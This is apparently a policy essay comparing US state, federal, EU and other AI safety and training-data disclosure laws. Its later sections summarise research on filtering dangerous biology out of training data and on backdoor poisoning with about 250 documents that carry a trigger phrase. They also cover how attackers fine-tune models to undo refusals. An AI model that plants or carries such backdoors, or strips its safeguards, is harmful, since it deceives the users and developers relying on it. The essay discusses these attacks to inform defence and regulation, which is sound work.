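The bill would preempt state rules on training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk. It would therefore affect AB 2013 much less than the June draft would, because the summaries AB 2013 requires mostly serve consumers and copyright owners. A state could ask whether a model had been trained on copyrighted novels, but probably not whether its developer had removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, which is the disclosure most useful for safety.

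The federal bill reserves outside verification for federal law, so California's proposed ASSURE Act would lose its state-assigned evaluators. The effect on the Act's emergency orders is less clear. The federal bill's list of displaced subjects doesn't include a state's power to suspend a model, but a court might still find that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of September. The bill will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it before ending on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

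### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed going further than either bill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Under his proposal, the government could block training it considered too risky, and a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

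The power to block training would apply earlier than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. If a developer planned a training run that it expected to produce a model able to break into almost any network, the Secretary would struggle to call that risk imminent before the model existed. Under Amodei's plan, the government could stop the run before it began, but officials would have to judge the model's dangers from a forecast. Neither bill has anything like the waiting period.

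Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a young competitor, and a power to block training could keep a rival from catching up. But the plan would also restrict Anthropic, and the waiting period would most burden the companies with the strongest models.

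If the strictest duties began at $10 billion in AI spending, as in the FRONTIER Act, few start-ups would ever face them. Sacks's charge is stronger against the power to block training, because officials would need technical advice on which runs were dangerous, and much of the expertise is inside companies that compete with each other.

### One national rule or state experiments

A developer usually sells the same model in all 50 states, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for people who cannot vote there. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft's sponsors call for greater uniformity and argue that lasting policy needs support from both parties. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, supporters of the draft say consistent national standards would help innovation.

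The federal government could also afford better oversight. Trahan's office says the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million now. New York's AI office has only just begun to hire. Federal agencies also have weapons experts and classified intelligence that a state emergency office lacks. Greater funding and expertise are a stronger argument for a national rule than the cost of complying with several state laws, because the three states' rules are so similar that a company can largely reuse one framework.

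The best argument for state experiments is that Congress drew on them for its own bills. It took its safety frameworks from California, its compliance audit from Illinois and its 72-hour deadline from New York. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had none of these to copy. A weak rule also does less harm in one state than in all of them, and states can correct their mistakes without waiting for Congress. State lawmakers fear losing that freedom, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

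Another objection is that rules on deployment can't be separated from rules on development. If a state bans biased hiring software, for example, the developer may need to retrain the model to remove the bias. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) warns that the June draft could therefore nullify many protections unrelated to catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's list of subjects largely addresses this objection.

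Both sides cite the Clean Air Act. Trahan's office points to it as a model of federal and state officials enforcing the same standards. The Center for American Progress cites it because it sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. Neither bill would let states do that for frontier safety. A federal baseline would keep the licensed auditors and the larger budget and still let California pass the ASSURE Act.

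A federal floor that left every state law in place would be harder to pass, because companies would gain little from it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) also reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Even with preemption, the June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

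If passing a federal law requires preempting state rules, Congress could at least delay the preemption. Each state rule could stay in force until its federal replacement took effect, which would close the gap of up to a year left by the June draft. AB 2013 would then remain law until Congress wrote its own training-data rule.

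## Safety rules and dataset rules compared

The four kinds of rule reveal different facts to different people, and some of those facts are much easier to check than others. The table covers the enacted laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU, including duties that begin in 2027 or 2028.

| | Safety plan | Audit | Incident report | Dataset summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | How a developer will find and reduce severe risks | Whether the developer complied with the law and its own plan | A short account of a serious event | Sources, size and kinds of training data |
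| Who must provide it | US states: developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. EU: providers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 | Illinois only: the same large developers | US states: all developers above 10^26. EU: providers of systemic-risk models | California: almost anyone offering generative AI to the public. EU: providers of general-purpose models, usually above 10^23 |
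| Who receives it | US states: the public. EU: the AI Office, with a public summary if needed | The public and officials, both with redactions | A state agency or the AI Office | The public |
| When | Before the duty starts, then a yearly review | Every year from 2028 | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours. EU Code: 2 to 15 days | By release |
| Who can check it | US states: employees, and an attorney general who suspects a breach. EU: the AI Office | The auditor, using company records | Officials, if they have other evidence of the event | California: nobody has a stated right to see the data. EU: the AI Office, but not work by work |
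| What the developer may withhold | Trade secrets and security details | The same | Individual reports stay confidential | California: no exception, but vague answers may be enough. EU: licensing partners, little-known private datasets, the mix of data |
| Penalty for a breach | California: up to $1 million. New York and Illinois: up to $1 million, then $3 million. EU: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | As for safety plans, but the US penalties name only large developers | California: none in the act itself. EU: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

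In the United States, only the audit requirement guarantees that an outsider reads a developer's records, and no company has to hire an auditor before 2028. Anyone can read a dataset summary on the day of release, but readers can't check it against the data.

### What three developers owe

Suppose three developers offer their products in California, Illinois and the EU. A company with $5 billion in revenue sells access to a chatbot trained with 1.2×10^26 operations. A start-up with $50 million in revenue has trained a model with 2.4×10^25 operations and lets anyone download its weights under an open-source licence. A firm with 12 employees runs an image generator trained with 10^22 operations.

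| | Large company | Open-weights start-up | Image firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries; training-data summary | Training-data summary | Training-data summary |
| Illinois | From 2027: registration, model reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries. From 2028: framework and yearly audit | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU | Safety duties, incident reports, copyright policy, training-data summary | The same | Nothing |

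The large company has the most duties, but many of them overlap. Latham & Watkins expects developers already prepared for the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits start. Under the Illinois act, the company must also make the risk summaries in its model reports machine-readable, renew its registration every year and pay a share of the state's costs. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, it could instead follow a federal rule that the state had designated as equivalent, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

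The start-up's legal duties depend almost entirely on where it does business. In the EU it has the same safety duties as the large company, because the exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk. The maximum fine of €15 million would be about a third of its yearly revenue. California and Illinois don't require it to report critical safety incidents, because its model is below their compute threshold.

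The start-up's model may well be the more dangerous of the two. The large company can watch how customers use its chatbot, block a suspicious account or withdraw the model. The start-up can't do any of these things once people have downloaded its model's weights, and a user with modest equipment can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The ASSURE Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would bring the start-up under at least some Californian safety duties.

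The image firm is too small for any of the safety laws to apply, and its model falls below the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. California still requires it to provide a summary covering the same twelve topics as the large company's. An illustrator whose work the firm copied has the same complaint regardless of the firm's size.

### Conduct and inputs

Safety rules concern conduct and events, such as testing a model before release or telling the state that an agent has escaped. A company writes its safety plan before it makes most of these decisions, so the plan can bind it. A training-data summary describes choices that the developer has already made. The image firm can comply with AB 2013 without removing any pictures from its dataset. If the summary shows that the firm scraped an illustrator's website, she may have a copyright claim, but the scraping itself doesn't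 violate the disclosure law.

How many companies a rule covers depends on the harm it addresses. Few developers can build a model that could contribute to a billion-dollar disaster, so lawmakers can ask a lot of each one. Dataset rules cover many more developers, because far more models exceed 10^23 operations than 10^26, and California's dataset law also covers models well below both thresholds. These rules have to be cheap to follow, since lawmakers can't expect a cooking website with five employees to pay auditors, as they can a company with $500 million in revenue.

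AB 2013 keeps the burden on small developers low by requiring little of every developer, including OpenAI. The EU does this better by letting small firms publish a shorter list of the websites they crawled. California could also require less of small developers without exempting them.

South Korea also keeps safety rules and dataset rules roughly separate, but China combines them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models (the threshold is 10^26 operations) to manage risks throughout a model's life and monitor safety incidents. It also requires providers of "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or hiring, to be able to explain their systems, including an overview of the training data. That duty is narrower than California's because it depends on how the system is used. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services include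 training data in the safety check. Providers must use lawful sources and explain the origin, size and type of their training data to regulators during inspections. Under an accompanying technical standard, they should reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes politically forbidden material. Chinese regulators can therefore learn more about a dataset than Californian ones can, but the public gets no summary comparable to California's.

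### xAI's arguments applied to safety plans

xAI's lawsuit concerns only AB 2013, but another developer could bring the same three constitutional claims against SB 53. The claim about trade secrets would be weaker, because SB 53 lets a company redact them and AB 2013 does not. The California Legislature also found that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company can't easily claim that something on its website is secret.

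A compelled-speech claim would probably be stronger against a safety rule than against a dataset rule. Judge Bernal treated training-data summaries as commercial speech, but a safety framework also covers models that a company uses only in house and doesn't sell. The framework has to explain how the company judges catastrophic risks, and experts disagree about how likely some of those risks are. A company whose managers think that loss of control over AI is science fiction would still have to publish a plan for it. This requirement resembles the opinions on content moderation in *X Corp. v. Bonta* more than a question about a dataset's age does.

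California would have good replies. Preventing mass deaths is a more important interest than informing shoppers, and the company could write in its framework that it considers the risk remote. The duty to follow a safety plan regulates conduct, so a court could uphold it even if it struck down the duty to publish the plan. California could then ask companies to file their frameworks confidentially, much as the EU does. But the Midas Project could not have compared OpenAI's framework with the company's conduct if the framework had been confidential.

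The claim about vagueness could succeed or fail. SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million, and courts usually expect more clarity from laws with penalties. But the company writes most of the wording it has to follow, and it can rewrite its framework if it finds it too vague.

### What companies disclose about data and risk

Before most of these laws took effect, researchers at Stanford and other universities measured how much companies disclosed voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each about whether a company had disclosed a particular fact. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could respond before the scores became final.

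Seventeen of the indicators cover how a company acquired its data and the data's basic properties, such as size and languages. Another seventeen cover risks, safeguards built into the model and monitoring after release. The table shows the total score for each group.

| Company | Data, out of 17 | Risk and monitoring, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 17 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 11 |
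| Google | 4 | 6 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The gap is larger than average at OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed a lot about risk and almost nothing about data. Meta showed the opposite pattern, and xAI scored zero in both groups. Three firms that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer) raise both averages considerably. The other ten companies average 2.1 for data and 4.7 for risk and monitoring.

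Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing information about their training data, while reporting risks can increase their liability if someone is harmed. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already built their public reputations partly on safety reports. SB 53 mostly required them to continue what they were doing, whereas AB 2013 required them to disclose information they had chosen to withhold. That probably helps explain why the dataset law has led to such vague summaries and a lawsuit.

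IBM's scores show that a company can disclose its data fully and stay in business. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to name its sources of licensed data. But its Granite model cost about $10 million to build, so IBM may have had much less to lose than a company training a frontier model.

The index has some limits as evidence. The average score on its 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers kept only nine indicators the same, so the fall doesn't measure how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers had to search for Anthropic's and xAI's disclosures themselves. The scores also show only whether a company disclosed something, so a company could earn a point for reporting an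 alarming risk.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Such overlap can distort safety evaluations as well as product comparisons. A model trained on the questions in a test of dangerous biology may look more dangerous than it is, and the company may take unnecessary precautions. It would be a much worse mistake to overestimate a model's safety, which can happen if the model was trained on the questions in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

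### Removing dangerous biology from the training data

Two experiments from 2025 show how much a dataset's contents can matter for safety. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents before training. This approach is particularly attractive for open-weights developers like the start-up, because the usual method is to train a finished model to refuse, and users can easily undo that training.

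The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They used another AI model to compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Any document with at least two of the terms was a candidate for removal. The stricter version of the filter removed all the candidates, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed candidates in the final stage of training and put harmless ones back, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

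The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, leaving 868. They also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' general knowledge and common sense did not measurably decline.

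In the more important test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text across 10,000 training steps. The models still resisted the attack, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to quickly undo a leading alternative safeguard, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

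These results are good evidence that filtering can work, but not that it would be enough for the start-up. By the usual rule of thumb, each experimental model took about 2.3×10^22 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of the start-up's total. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from general biology. Filtered models could also use dangerous information if a prompt contained it, and combining this with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from the data sometimes made a model easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to such text to recognise it.

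### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

A developer also needs to know whether an attacker has planted harmful documents in its dataset. Such documents can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user enters a particular phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find it because the testers don't know the phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' usual assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. If so, poisoning a large model would be impractical, because even 0.1% of its data is an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, gave the larger models proportionally more clean data, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each of these contained ordinary text,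 then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers also fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the percentage. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

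If the same number of poisoned documents were enough for the start-up's model, trained on 20 trillion tokens, the poison would make up about one token in 48 million. It might not be enough, because that model has 15 times as many parameters as the largest one in the experiment. Making a model write gibberish is also much less harmful than making it sabotage a computer network. Further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors would survive the safety training that companies do before release. Still, their experiment shows that a very large dataset gives a developer less protection against poisoning than researchers had thought.

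### What the required summaries would reveal

Neither the Californian nor the European summary would reliably reveal whether a developer had filtered out dangerous biology. Under AB 2013, a developer must say whether it cleaned its data and why, and the start-up could answer that it did so to improve quality. In the EU template, a company describes how it avoided illegal content, but a virology paper is usually legal. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what or how much they had removed, how they had done it or how they had judged the result.

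The safety laws are more likely to bring out this information. If the large company relied on filtering to reduce biological risk, it would have good reason to list filtering among the precautions in its SB 53 framework. In Illinois, an auditor could then compare that promise with the company's records. The start-up has no framework in either state. In Europe, it would have to tell the AI Office about its safeguards if it signed the Code of Practice, which mentions filtering training data as one option. American law therefore requires the least safety information about data from a developer that can rely on few other safeguards.

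Readers could not learn about poisoned documents from a summary, because the developer wouldn't know about them when writing it. The 420,000 poisoned tokens would also fall far below the EU's cutoff for naming a public dataset. If the 13-billion-parameter model had been trained only on public text, the 3% cutoff would have been 7.8 billion tokens, more than 18,000 times as many.

A detailed summary could still help after someone discovered the attack. Suppose researchers found 250 poisoned pages that an attacker had placed on a hobby forum in March 2026. They could look for the forum in developers' lists of crawled domains, check the collection dates and warn the companies that might have copied the pages. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a collection period that includes that month but names no domains, so it would be little help.

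### When publication could cause harm

Some facts about training data would be useful to attackers as well as researchers.

| Fact | Who could use it | Possible harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents removed, by broad subject | Researchers comparing safeguards | Very little |
| Test scores with and without filtering | Outside evaluators | Little, if the questions stay private |
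| Exact filter terms and cutoffs | Other developers | An attacker could write text that passes the filter |
| The removed documents | Other developers building filters | An attacker could use them to restore the missing knowledge |
| Sites the company will crawl next | Website owners | An attacker would know where to plant text |

The case for secrecy is clearest for the documents removed from training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that attackers may find it harder to obtain good fine-tuning data than computing power. The fairly harmless documents and questions used in their tests had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare. A public collection of everything a frontier developer considered too dangerous to train on could save an attacker much of that work. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the filtered dataset as a precaution.

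Secrecy about general methods and results is harder to justify. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their findings might encourage attacks but argue that publication helps defenders more. An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer can inspect the dataset and the finished model, but a developer that thinks poisoning is impossible has no reason to inspect them. The researchers also published no code or data that would have made an attack easier.

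Whether to publish lists of crawled websites is harder to decide. An attacker could use one to find a small site that a developer copies regularly and that is easy to edit or cheap to buy. But attackers can already guess that developers use Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and a developer may not return to the sites it crawled in the past. The benefits to copyright owners and to anyone tracing a known attack probably justify publishing the main domains, as the EU requires. Future crawling schedules have little public value and should stay private.

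California could require developers to publish the share of documents they removed for safety reasons, the broad subjects of those documents and how removing them affected test scores. A developer that hadn't filtered its data would have to say so. Officials could see the filter terms confidentially, but AB 2013 gives no state agency a role in receiving them. If legislators put the requirement in SB 53 instead, the Office of Emergency Services could receive the information, but the start-up would be exempt unless legislators also lowered the compute threshold.
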